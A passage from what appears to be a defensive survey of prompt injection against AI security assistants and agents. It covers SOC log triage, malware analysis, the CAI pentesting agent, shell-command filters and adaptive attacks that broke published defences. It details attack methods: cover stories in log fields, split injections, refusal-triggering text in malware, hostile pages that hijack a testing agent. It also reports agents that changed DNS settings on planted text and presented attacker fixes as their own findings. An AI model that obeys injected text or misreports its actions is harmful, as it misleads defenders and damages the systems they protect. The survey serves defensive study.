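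For labels, structured prompts alone had the lowest average. False claims of authority got 68% of malicious entries labelled benign in the naive version, 15% with structured prompts and 33% with constrained output. With 120 entries per condition, the margin of error is roughly seven to nine percentage points, so the rise from 15% to 33% is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise is also odd, because constrained output is the structured prompt plus a conversion step. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that false claims of authority push more decisions towards benign when the model has only two answers to choose from. But they describe a format with three labels, and they did not test this explanation. The conversion step may instead have turned some hedged answers into benign ones.

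Constrained output helped more with summaries and recommendations, where it stopped the model from repeating the attacker's wording. But it could not correct a misreading. In 38% of summaries, forged structure led the model to misread the entry as harmless and pick the harmless template.

Summaries were the weakest point throughout. Forged structure spoiled 96% of them in the naive version, but none of those was counted as explicitly labelling the event benign. The model usually left out the attack, described it mildly or concluded that no action was needed. Across all four kinds of text, only about eight of the roughly 180 bad naive summaries carried the label, so a monitor that searches for a benign verdict would miss nearly all of them. (The count seems to cover only formal verdicts, since one of the bad summaries that Pandey and Bhujang quote says the event "has been classified as benign".)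 To catch the unlabelled ones, software would have to compare each summary with the underlying log, for instance by checking that the summary mentions the SQL injection that an ordinary detection rule had already found.

### How far the numbers carry

The experiment used one small model from 2024. The logs were synthetic, and real ones contain truncated fields and vendor-specific formats that could help or hinder an attack. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's Salesforce poster at DEF CON 34, addresses this limitation by tracing which attacker-controlled fields remain after logs pass through a production SIEM. Pandey and Bhujang also gave the model one entry at a time, whereas an analyst normally wants a summary of many.

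The attacks were also fixed. Nobody rewrote them after seeing the filter or the model's answers, so the results with sanitisation in particular are probably optimistic.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program with no language model in it, and calibrated its answers to earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that direct overrides would get 92% of malicious entries labelled benign in the naive version, but the actual figure was zero. Its prediction of 95% for forged structure in naive summaries was almost exactly right, but across all conditions its average error was 22 to 30 percentage points, depending on the task. They conclude that such simulations can suggest hypotheses but cannot show that a model is robust. Their own results call for the same caution, since tests on gpt-4o-mini may predict the behaviour of late-2026 models as poorly as the earlier research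 predicted that of gpt-4o-mini.

### Newer models resist orders and accept cover stories

The closest test on current models supports the main pattern. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company with 35 log sources and had two Google models decide which alerts to close as benign. Fixed instructions planted in the logs led Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model, to close only one attack and led Gemini 4 to close none.

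He then gave the attacker feedback. Another model wrote a short text for a field that the attacker controlled, saw only the verdict and tried again. The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Of 27 attacks that flash-lite had not already closed by mistake, it closed six at the attacker's first attempt and 15 within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed four of 24 at the first attempt and no others within four attempts.

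The models' ordinary mistakes did about as much damage as the injections. Without any injected text, flash-lite closed 19 of the 46 attacks in that test, and Gemini 4 closed four of 28. An organisation that removed every injection from its logs could still miss attacks this way.

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split when language models examined malware files. The attack added a section of text that never runs to each file. This text presented the file as part of a legitimate security product and its suspicious functions as normal for such a product. Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated 35 of the original files malicious. Direct orders changed none of these verdicts to benign, while the cover story changed 30. Neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.7 rated any of the 35 altered files benign. GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of them below malicious, but it had rated nine of those only suspicious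 before the attack.

The cover story's success depended on how well it fit the malware's behavior. Malware that logs keystrokes and captures the screen resembles a security agent, which may do both. When the researchers tried the same approach on Linux malware, much of it written for household devices, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated only 16 of 40 files benign, and the other two models' verdicts hardly changed.

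Other tests of log injection report widely different success rates. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 83.4% across three production models without defences. *The blind sentinel* (Emerging Evaluations Project) reports 16.1% across five open models and nine conditions. The models, injected texts and definitions of success all differ, so an organisation could learn little about its own assistant from either figure.

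Karanjai and colleagues also tested a combination of input filtering, a hardened prompt and output checks, which Pandey and Bhujang had left out. The combination cut successful attacks by about 90%, leaving 8.4%. Another of their attacks splits the injected text over several log entries, so that each fragment looks harmless to a filter that checks one entry at a time. The model reads the entries together and can reassemble the text. This attack succeeded 76.4% of the time.

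Filters can miss an injection even when it arrives in one piece. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested commercial filters on 32 injections embedded in realistic cloud logs. Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged one and Google's Model Armor flagged none, although both caught the same texts without the surrounding log. Shah thinks the timestamps, service names and error messages make an injected command look like ordinary operational text. A SOC that tests its filter only on bare injections will therefore overestimate how well it works on real logs.

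### Text for AI analysts in real malware

Malware authors had begun experimenting with instructions aimed at AI models by mid-2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample containing an instruction for any AI model that examined it. The instruction failed against the models Check Point tested, and the sample looked like an isolated component or an experiment. Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls it the first documented case of its kind. In an article in the AI Incident Database, Check Point's Eli Smadja described the malware as naive but expected attackers' methods to improve.

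By 2026, some attackers were trying to stop the analysis. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on malicious code that came with text about nuclear and biological weapons. A model trained to refuse such topics may stop before it reaches the malicious part. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) describes a fake request of this kind in a malicious script, and ESET's *GuardBreaker* covers the same trick in a code comment.

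A macOS backdoor linked to North Korea carried text aimed at AI triage tools, according to *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026). The malware tries to make the analysis show errors (Fadilpašić, 2026, *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts*). Cisco's threat researchers call any attempt to obstruct or defeat automated AI analysis "AI-analysis evasion" (Fetterman, 2026, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*).

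An attacker can cause a refusal or an error without getting the model to misclassify anything. The damage depends on how the surrounding software handles the result. If it treats a file with no verdict as clean, the attack succeeds. Choi and colleagues ranked an "unknown" verdict closer to benign than to suspicious because nobody acts on it straight away. The remedy is ordinary code that sends every refusal, error and timeout to another detector or a person. A request for nuclear weapon designs inside a script is itself a reason to examine the script more closely.

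False reports do more harm when the model reading them can act. *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access* (Coker, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm Tenet. An attacker plants text in a web request that Cloudflare's firewall blocks and logs word for word. When an analyst asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests, the agent treats the planted text as a genuine finding. In the demonstration, the agent changed the company's DNS settings, which direct its web traffic and email, and reported the problem as solved. The technique succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a setup that Cloudflare recommends.

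Tenet found similar routes through two services that collect error reports from software. Datadog customers often leave a key public because their websites need it, and anyone with the key can file a false alert. Sentry's AI read a false report and presented the attacker's proposed fix as its own conclusion, without identifying the source. A coding agent then trusted that conclusion.

Tenet, a vendor, claims that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but the supporting figures only show that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A company is exposed only if it also lets an agent read the affected logs and change something important.

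Shah gave eight models tools and permission to fix problems. The share of trials in which a model issued an injected command word for word ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. When he told the models to investigate without fixing anything, the share was below 2% for seven of them but 30% for Llama. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the trials where it had permission to act. Removing the tools that make changes is safer than asking a model not to use them.

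### Keeping facts apart from claims

Pandey and Bhujang recommend tracking where the content of each field came from, known as its provenance, and preserving that record all the way to the analyst's screen. In a web log, for example, the defender's server supplies the time and the response code, while the visitor supplies the user agent. The assistant's interface would show this difference and display the visitor's text so that nobody could mistake it for part of the system.

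Giving the model that information is not enough. The structured prompt already described field values as untrusted, but forged structure still spoiled 75% of summaries. Choi and colleagues ran a similar test, telling the model that all text in a file was attacker-controlled and asking it to verify any claims. This reduced the number of malicious files that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated benign from 29 to 15 out of 35, so the model still missed 43% of them.

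Choi and colleagues therefore propose that ordinary software check claims before the model reads them. If a file is labelled as coming from a certain company, software can check its digital signature and report the claim to the model as verified, unverified or contradicted. A SOC could do the same with a log entry that cites a repair ticket, by looking up the ticket and checking that it covers that machine at that time. Choi and colleagues have not tested these checks, and some claims have no independent record to check against. Verification can also mislead, since some malware is signed with a trusted certificate.

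Pandey and Bhujang also recommend requiring a model to cite the fields that support a benign verdict, and provenance makes this requirement more useful. Suppose an assistant labels a login harmless and cites the user agent, which describes the visitor as an approved scanner. Software can check the field's provenance, find that the visitor wrote it, and reject the verdict. If the assistant instead cites an entry in the SOC's own list of approved scanners, software can confirm that the visitor's address is on the list and accept the verdict.

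Without that check, a citation proves little. The models in Canale's simulation never cited an event that did not exist, yet those that received every alert left between 31% and 44% of the detected attacks with no open alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a model that makes the final decision on an alert after one model has proposed a classification and another has challenged it. Under these instructions, missing an attack is far worse than escalating a harmless event. For the model to close an alert, the evidence should "affirmatively explain the activity as benign" or show no sign of an attack. This standard is sensible for trustworthy data, but an attacker's cover story can also explain the activity as benign. The standard protects against a good cover story only if the explanation has to come from a source the attacker cannot write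 to.

### Limiting what the model may close

For serious alerts, Pandey and Bhujang want a person to make the decision, with the assistant's output serving only as advice. This prevents a wrong label from closing a case by itself. It gives less protection against a bad summary, because an analyst who reads only the summary makes the same mistake as the model. Having a person decide also uses up much of the time the assistant saves, and saving time is the usual reason for buying one.

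Canale tested a compromise design in which fixed rules decide which alerts the model may close. Conventional detectors first combine signals about a person, device or service into a risk score between 0 and 1. Alerts scoring 0.9 or more go straight to an analyst. The model reviews most of the rest, but can close an alert only if it labels it benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. All other alerts also go to an analyst.

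In three simulated two-day periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of these reached analysts regardless of Gemini 4's answers. Whether analysts saw the other 25 depended on the model, which hid none of them and reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed some alerts about real attacks, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that stayed open. An adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time for the same reason. In three further simulations, Gemini 4 hid four of the 23 attacks that depended on its answers, so hiding none in the first three was partly luck.

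The confidence rule is the weaker part of the design. A small model that Canale trained for the job always gave a confidence of 0.9, so the rule never stopped it, and one version hid 15 of the 25 attacks. The risk score is harder to manipulate because it does not depend on the model's answer, but it is only as reliable as the detectors it uses. The whole system, including those detectors, found only 14 of 81 attacks of types the rules had not been tuned for.

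### Sieve: a model that writes the query

*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) describes Sieve, a system that keeps its language model away from most of the log. The model writes a program, and the program reads the log.

An analyst might ask which addresses had ten or more failed logins within any five minutes. Sieve gives the model this question, an example of each message format in the log and, in most configurations, 100 randomly sampled lines. The model writes a short Python program. Sieve scans the code and rejects it if it uses prohibited functions, such as those that write files or start other programs. It then runs the program on the whole log in a sandbox with no outbound network access and checks that the result has the right columns and data types. If any step fails, the model gets the error message and up to four more attempts.

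Luo and colleagues tested Sieve with 133 questions about five kinds of log, with 659,045 lines in total. On complex questions, which involve counting or linking events, Sieve's average F1 was about 90 out of 100, compared with 66 for scripts of the kind an analyst might write in a few minutes. The researchers wrote those scripts themselves, and a specialist with more time would do better. On simple searches, Sieve scored 97 and the scripts scored 94.

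When the model answers by writing a program, injected text can change the answer only if it is among the examples the model sees and makes the model write the wrong program. A program that counts failed logins gives the same count even if a username claims to come from the SOC administrator. In the largest log, with 377,653 lines, a particular line has about a 0.03% chance of being in the random sample. An attacker can more easily get a line into the examples of message formats. One of the tools that selects these examples keeps the first line of every new format it finds, so making a line look unlike the others might be enough.

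Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a crafted log line could lead to code that passes every check and returns the wrong rows. They did not test how often this happens. Generated code can also give wrong results without an attacker. For one question about invalid sequences of network messages, the program found only 19% of the relevant records, though nearly everything it returned was correct. They argue that an analyst would have to reason about a misleading log line anyway. That is only partly reassuring, because an analyst who receives a neat table may never look at the lines that shaped the program. However, the analyst can inspect the program, and it gives the same answer each time. For sensitive logs, Luo and colleagues suggest having a person review the code, or generating several programs and comparing their results.

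Sieve protects the analyst by doing less than an assistant does. It answers a precise question and leaves a person to judge whether something is an attack, so it cannot sort through thousands of alerts that nobody has asked about. The rows it returns can still contain text written by an attacker, and that text reaches a model if the analyst pastes the rows into an assistant and asks for a summary.

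## A penetration-testing agent's filters, and defences retested by adaptive attackers

Sieve runs its model's code in a sandbox without outbound network access. A penetration-testing agent, which attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, cannot work under that restriction because it has to connect to other machines, read their responses and choose its next command accordingly.

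Cybersecurity AI (CAI) is Alias Robotics' open-source framework for building penetration-testing agents. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, showed that a hostile server could take over a CAI agent that was testing it, and then described filters that stopped every attack they tried. Rynning, who works at Oracle, had discovered and reported the flaw. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, so this was partly the company testing its own product.

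### How a server took over its tester

In the demonstration, a CAI agent examined a web server. It requested the server's headers, which looked ordinary, and then fetched the page. The page contained a note, written as if for the system, that claimed the page had a vulnerability and supplied an encoded command. The agent decoded the command, reported that it had found a weakness in the target, and prepared to run the command. Running it would have given the server's operator control of the agent's machine, but the researchers intercepted it less than 20 seconds after the agent first contacted the server.

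CAI had already put markers around the server's reply to instruct the model to treat it as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the model took these markers as a sign that the content was trustworthy, but they report no comparison without the markers.

The agent's job made the attack easier. An email assistant has little reason to run a command it finds in a message, but penetration testing involves finding suspicious commands and encoded text, and often decoding them, so the planted note looked like what the agent was there to find. Another version of the attack made the agent send its environment variables, which often include keys for paid services, to the server. An attacker could leave such a server running and collect keys from security teams that scanned it.

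### Four layers of filters

The first layer is a container, an isolated Linux environment that the user has to switch on and can throw away after each session. A hijacked agent then does its damage inside the container and can less easily reach the host. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning warn that a flaw in the container software could still let an attacker out. The container also doesn't prevent the hijacking, and an attacker can use any keys or network access the agent has inside it.

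The second layer checks responses from tools. When the agent downloads a page with one of two common command-line programs, this layer searches the response for text typical of an injected command. If it finds a match, it sends the model an error instead of the page. Otherwise, it labels the response as external data and passes it on.

The third layer checks what the agent writes to disk. Some attacks bypassed the checks on commands by asking the agent to save a script rather than run a command directly. CAI now refuses to create a script that would decode hidden text and execute it.

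The fourth layer validates the model's input and output. Pattern matching screens the input, and an AI model checks it for subtler attempts at manipulation. On output, software blocks web requests that would insert the result of another command, the technique used to steal environment variables. One setting turns the guardrails off.

### What no successes in 140 attempts can show

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning wrote 14 variants of the attack and tried each one ten times. Without the guards, 128 of the 140 attempts (91%) succeeded, and with them none did. The success rate without the guards ranged from 70% for instructions hidden in code comments to 100% for plain commands.

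The guards added an average delay of 12.3 milliseconds, which is too short for a call to a large language model, so simple pattern matching probably did most of the filtering. The paper does not report which layer stopped which attack. It claims a false positive rate below 0.1% but describes no test on harmless pages. This is a serious gap because penetration testers often read documentation and vulnerability reports full of real shell commands.

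A standard calculation shows how much a run of failures can prove. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time, solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For n = 140, it gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 2%.

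That bound applies only to further attempts drawn from the same set of attacks, and even for those it is too low. A pattern filter that catches a text once will catch it every time, so repeating each variant ten times adds very little evidence. Counting the 14 variants instead of the 140 attempts raises the bound to about 20%.

Even 20% would be justified only if the 14 variants were a random sample of the attacks CAI will face and the filters had never encountered them before. Neither condition holds. The filters were a response to these attacks, and the paper's example pattern for the second layer includes a phrase from the researchers' test pages. The zero shows that the filters work as designed, but it gives no bound on the success rate of an attacker who words the note differently.

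Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning partly accept this. They call the protection fragile and note that it blocks attacks without removing the underlying weakness. But they also write that the result proves effective countermeasures are feasible, which is a stronger claim than their test supports.

Two later flaws in CAI show what such a test can miss. In December 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67511* (2025), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rated the severity of a flaw in the tool that CAI agents use to log in to other machines 9.6 out of 10. The tool sanitised the password and command, but not the username, host or port. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-302* (2026), a hostile target could leave fake login details for the agent to find, and if the agent used them, the attacker's command would run on the tester's own machine. This is close to what Kim and colleagues call malicious data injection,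 because the attacker did not have to give the model an instruction.

The other flaw concerned a list of safe commands. CAI let its file-search tool run without human approval because the program behind it normally only looks for files. But certain arguments make that program run other commands, according to *CVE-2026-25130 Detail*, a January 2026 entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The developers have fixed this, and in April Alias Robotics announced on its *Security Automation* page that a new version had stronger prompt security.

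### When the filter and the shell read a command differently

Many agents besides CAI check a command's text to decide whether it is safe. *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey by the security firm Adversa AI, covers eleven popular open-source agents that write code or operate a computer, but not CAI.

An agent passes each command to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands and runs them. The shell rewrites the text according to its own rules before running it, but a typical filter checks the text before this rewriting. An attacker can therefore use decades-old tricks to write a command that matches none of the filter's forbidden patterns but becomes a forbidden command once the shell rewrites it. Adding more patterns helps little, because the filter still checks different text from what the shell runs.

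Adversa AI found an exploitable weakness in ten of the eleven agents, but only five of the ten failed because of a filter. Three of these (Hermes, opencode and Goose) matched patterns against the raw text and let nearly everything through. Opencode's filter missed all 16 test commands and Goose's missed 22 of 23. Cline and Roo Code did better by splitting each command into words first. Cline missed 2 of 13 commands and Roo Code missed 4 of 18. Three others had no filter and relied on a person to approve each command, and the remaining two ran commands in a container that users could switch off.

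The researchers also ran complete attacks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. It reliably refused direct requests to run a destructive command, but issued the same command when a project file presented it as routine work. The command could do damage only if the user had also turned on automatic approval or turned off the container. Both are common where agents run unattended.

The exception was Continue, a coding agent that works out what the shell will do before it judges a command. Its check has five steps:

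1. It splits the command into the same pieces that the shell will use.
2. If any piece contains a variable, whose value the shell would fill in later, it asks the user for permission.
3. It extracts any command nested inside another and judges it by the same rules. The whole command can never get a more lenient verdict than the part inside it.
4. If the command would send its output to a program that executes code, it asks for permission.
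5. It compares the result with a list of destructive commands that no user setting can allow.

None of 21 test commands got through this check without a request for permission. Continue "successfully blocked all tested bypasses", as SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports, but only in its default mode. When Adversa AI ran Continue from the command line with automatic approval, it treated every request for permission as granted, and 18 of 24 attack commands ran or would have run, while the six on the forbidden list stayed blocked.

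The check is also tiresome because many ordinary commands contain variables or nested commands. Adversa AI expects several unnecessary approval prompts per session, and such prompts lead people to switch on automatic approval. Continue can still miss a normally harmless program run with harmful options, the same kind of mistake CAI made with its file search.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

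GuardFall concerned filters on commands. Earlier, in October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions published a broader test of defences that act on the model or its input. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero when first published. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants harmful content from the model.

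The twelve defences fall into four types.

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a passage to the prompt that an algorithm has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
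- **Filtering.** Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate model to look for attacks.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text. If the model fails, the text has probably redirected it. MELON runs the agent a second time, with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call must have come from the returned text and not from the user.

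In every attack, the attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how well each one works against the defended system, and uses the best to produce new candidates. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. Gradient methods, which the researchers found unreliable, use the model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model, which gets five tries per session and learns from its scores. In the search method, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts and another model rates the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. The fourth method was a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

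The table shows results from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work while an attacker plants text in the output of the agent's tools. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark, and the adaptive attack is the search method.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Legitimate tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
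|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, itself a trained model, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

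GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack completely even with no defence, so any new defence tested on that model with that attack would have got a perfect score, whether or not it worked.

The successful texts rarely looked like attacks. Many presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request did not help. Filters could detect little of this text without also flagging a lot of ordinary business writing. Two of them already flagged so much ordinary writing that the agent completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 74% without a filter. Against MELON, the search found texts whose instructions applied only during the real run, not during the summary.

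Human attackers did at least as well as the automated search. They broke every defence in the contest, although the organisers did not tell them which defences were present, or that there might be any. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

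### How much this proves

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers' search method the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which few real attackers would see. They justify this by saying they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it takes, although a security team needs to know both.

When the search succeeded against a defended Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed only 14 to 46 queries. An attacker who sent 46 strange log entries to one company might well attract attention, but could also practise in private by buying the product, or downloading it if it is open source. Skylight Cyber worked out its attack on Cylance in much this way, by studying the product.

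The paper's summary concludes that prompting defences add no robustness, yet Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The researchers expect a larger search budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, but have not shown it. They also did not test designs such as CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Their attacks could not have worked against CaMeL in most of these scenarios.

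No one who developed the defences appears to have published a direct reply. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recounts that Zhan and colleagues had already bypassed eight injection defences earlier in 2025, each more than half the time, so the general finding would have been hard to dispute. Later researchers have mostly responded by building new defences and testing them against adaptive attacks.

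Nasr and colleagues warn that testing against small sets of fixed attacks is misleading. If the only evidence for a defence is that it stops nearly every attack in a public benchmark, they found, it often breaks more easily than most. They consider automated adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient, and recommend that people attack the system too. The defence's own developers should do this first, then release it in a form that others can easily attack.

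The last piece of advice is to distrust automatic grading. In the StruQ test, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which achieved nothing, so the researchers checked successful attacks by hand. More generally, they argue that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that it can at most show that determined attempts to break the defence failed.

### Retests in 2026

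Tests published since then support the main finding, but the size of the effect varies widely with the attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark that generates its own adaptive attacks. The best earlier attack succeeded 5.7% of the time against a filter called DataFilter, while AutoDojo's attack succeeded 33.4% of the time with the same number of queries. Against PIGuard, the rate rose from 18.1% to 28.0%.

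Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a policy outside the model, held up better. AutoDojo's attack succeeded against it 7.7% of the time, compared with the 0.5% to 4.2% that Progent's developers had reported, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also retested five of the twelve defences, using six adaptive attacks on a small open model. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 32% of the time on average. The rate was about 28% with Spotlighting, PromptGuard or Data Sentinel, 21% with MELON, 16% with Prompt Sandwiching, and 3% with RETA, a new defence that the paper proposes. Two of the six attacks never succeeded against RETA, but the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only 40 cases per attack. By the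 rule of three, zero successes in 40 cases is compatible with a true rate as high as about 7%, even for attacks of exactly the same kind.

Training can protect models better than it did in 2025. Nasr and colleagues had noted that in image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks never worked for long, and that only generating new attacks during training produced meaningful robustness. *SecPO* (2026) applies adversarial training to prompt injection. On a small Llama model trained with SecPO, one adaptive attack still succeeded within 800 attempts in 12% of cases, down from 89% with Meta-SecAlign, and the model lost no ability on ordinary tasks.

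The clearest success was a filter written in ordinary application code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations, all aimed at extracting secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The filter, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This task suits a filter because software can search for a known secret. A check for whether a summary of an attack is misleading would be much harder to write.

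Adapting an attack has also become easy. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants such as Claude Code can read a defence's source code, identify its hidden assumptions and write attacks that exploit them. This raised attack success rates against three defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON, by up to 50–60%.

Most attackers on the open web don't seem to have made this effort yet. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections that a commercial browsing agent had met on real websites. When replayed word for word, these succeeded on between 0.5% and 4% of tasks, depending on the model. The researchers then used software to revise each injection based on the agent's responses, and success rose to between 31% and 95%. A company that measures its risk from the injections it has already received will therefore get a low estimate that holds only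 while attackers make little effort.

### Contests and system cards

AI companies now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the documents released with a new model. The results have improved quickly, but they depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets and what task the model is doing.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the attack would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The actual figures are lower because the attack never succeeds in some scenarios and succeeds quickly in others. Neither the single-attempt rate nor the rate for a persistent attacker can therefore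 be calculated from the other, so a system card needs to give both.

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that attack success depends heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Extra safeguards reduced the latter figure only to 57.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar difference in OpenAI's results, with a low failure rate for injections typed into the chat and a higher one for those arriving through outside content and tools, which supply almost everything a security agent reads.

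By autumn 2026, the best models resisted nearly all the attacks in public tests. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks from Gray Swan's human contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But these are transfer attacks, which people wrote against other models, so they are another fixed set when used to test a new model.

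Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore built a stronger attacker. They created 100 simulated tasks in which an agent has two unrelated sets of tools, such as one for booking a tutor and one for recording health data. The user's request needs only one set, and the attacker has to make the agent call a particular tool from the other with exactly the right details. Most of these calls are harmless in themselves, so a model cannot pass the test just by recognising dangerous actions.

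The attacker is a swarm of 16 AI agents working in pairs. Each agent can test up to 20 texts per task, for a maximum of 320. The agents see how the target responded and how close they came to succeeding, share notes, and can copy the best attempts so far. The table gives the share of tasks in which at least one text succeeded.

| Target model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
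|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

The top row shows the limit of the rule of three. Gemini 3.8 Flash broke none of the 100 tasks, which would give an upper bound of about 3%, but a stronger model then broke 13 of them with the same number of tries against the same target.

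The bottom three rows matter to security teams that run open models on their own machines to keep logs private. The models in those rows perform well on ordinary benchmarks but showed almost no resistance to attack here.

Attackers also improve with practice. When the swarm started with no stored strategies but could carry successful ideas from one task to the next, Gemini 4 Argon's success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 tries rose from 65% to 95%.

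Google switched off the separate classifiers and other defences that normally surround its models for these tests, so real products should do better than these figures. In a small test on AgentDojo with those defences on, a weaker version of the attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, using at most 25 queries in each. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that hardening the model alone is not enough.

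### What a sound evaluation reports

A report on a defence should start by describing what the attacker knows about the defence, what feedback they get, how many attempts they can make, and which model or people write the attacks. For CAI, a realistic attacker has a copy of the source code and can test attacks against the filters privately until one passes. A test with this attacker would use the 14 variants only as a starting point.

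The developers should finish the defence before anyone writes the attacks used to test it. If they repair the filters after an attack succeeds, they can reuse that attack to check that the repair keeps working, but they need new attacks to measure robustness. The test report should give the number of distinct attacks, the number of attempts, and the share of targets broken after one, ten and a hundred attempts. If no attack succeeds, it should give an upper bound on the success rate and describe the set of attacks to which that bound applies.

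To measure a defence's effect, testers have to run the same attacks against the system without it. If there are several layers, switching them off one at a time shows what each one contributes. In CAI, this could reveal that the container only limits the damage and that a few patterns do all the blocking.

Testers also need realistic legitimate tasks to measure false denials and task completion, because a filter that blocked everything would also stop all 140 attacks. For a penetration-testing agent, these tasks involve pages full of genuine shell commands, harmless encoded text and real vulnerabilities that the agent is supposed to exploit.

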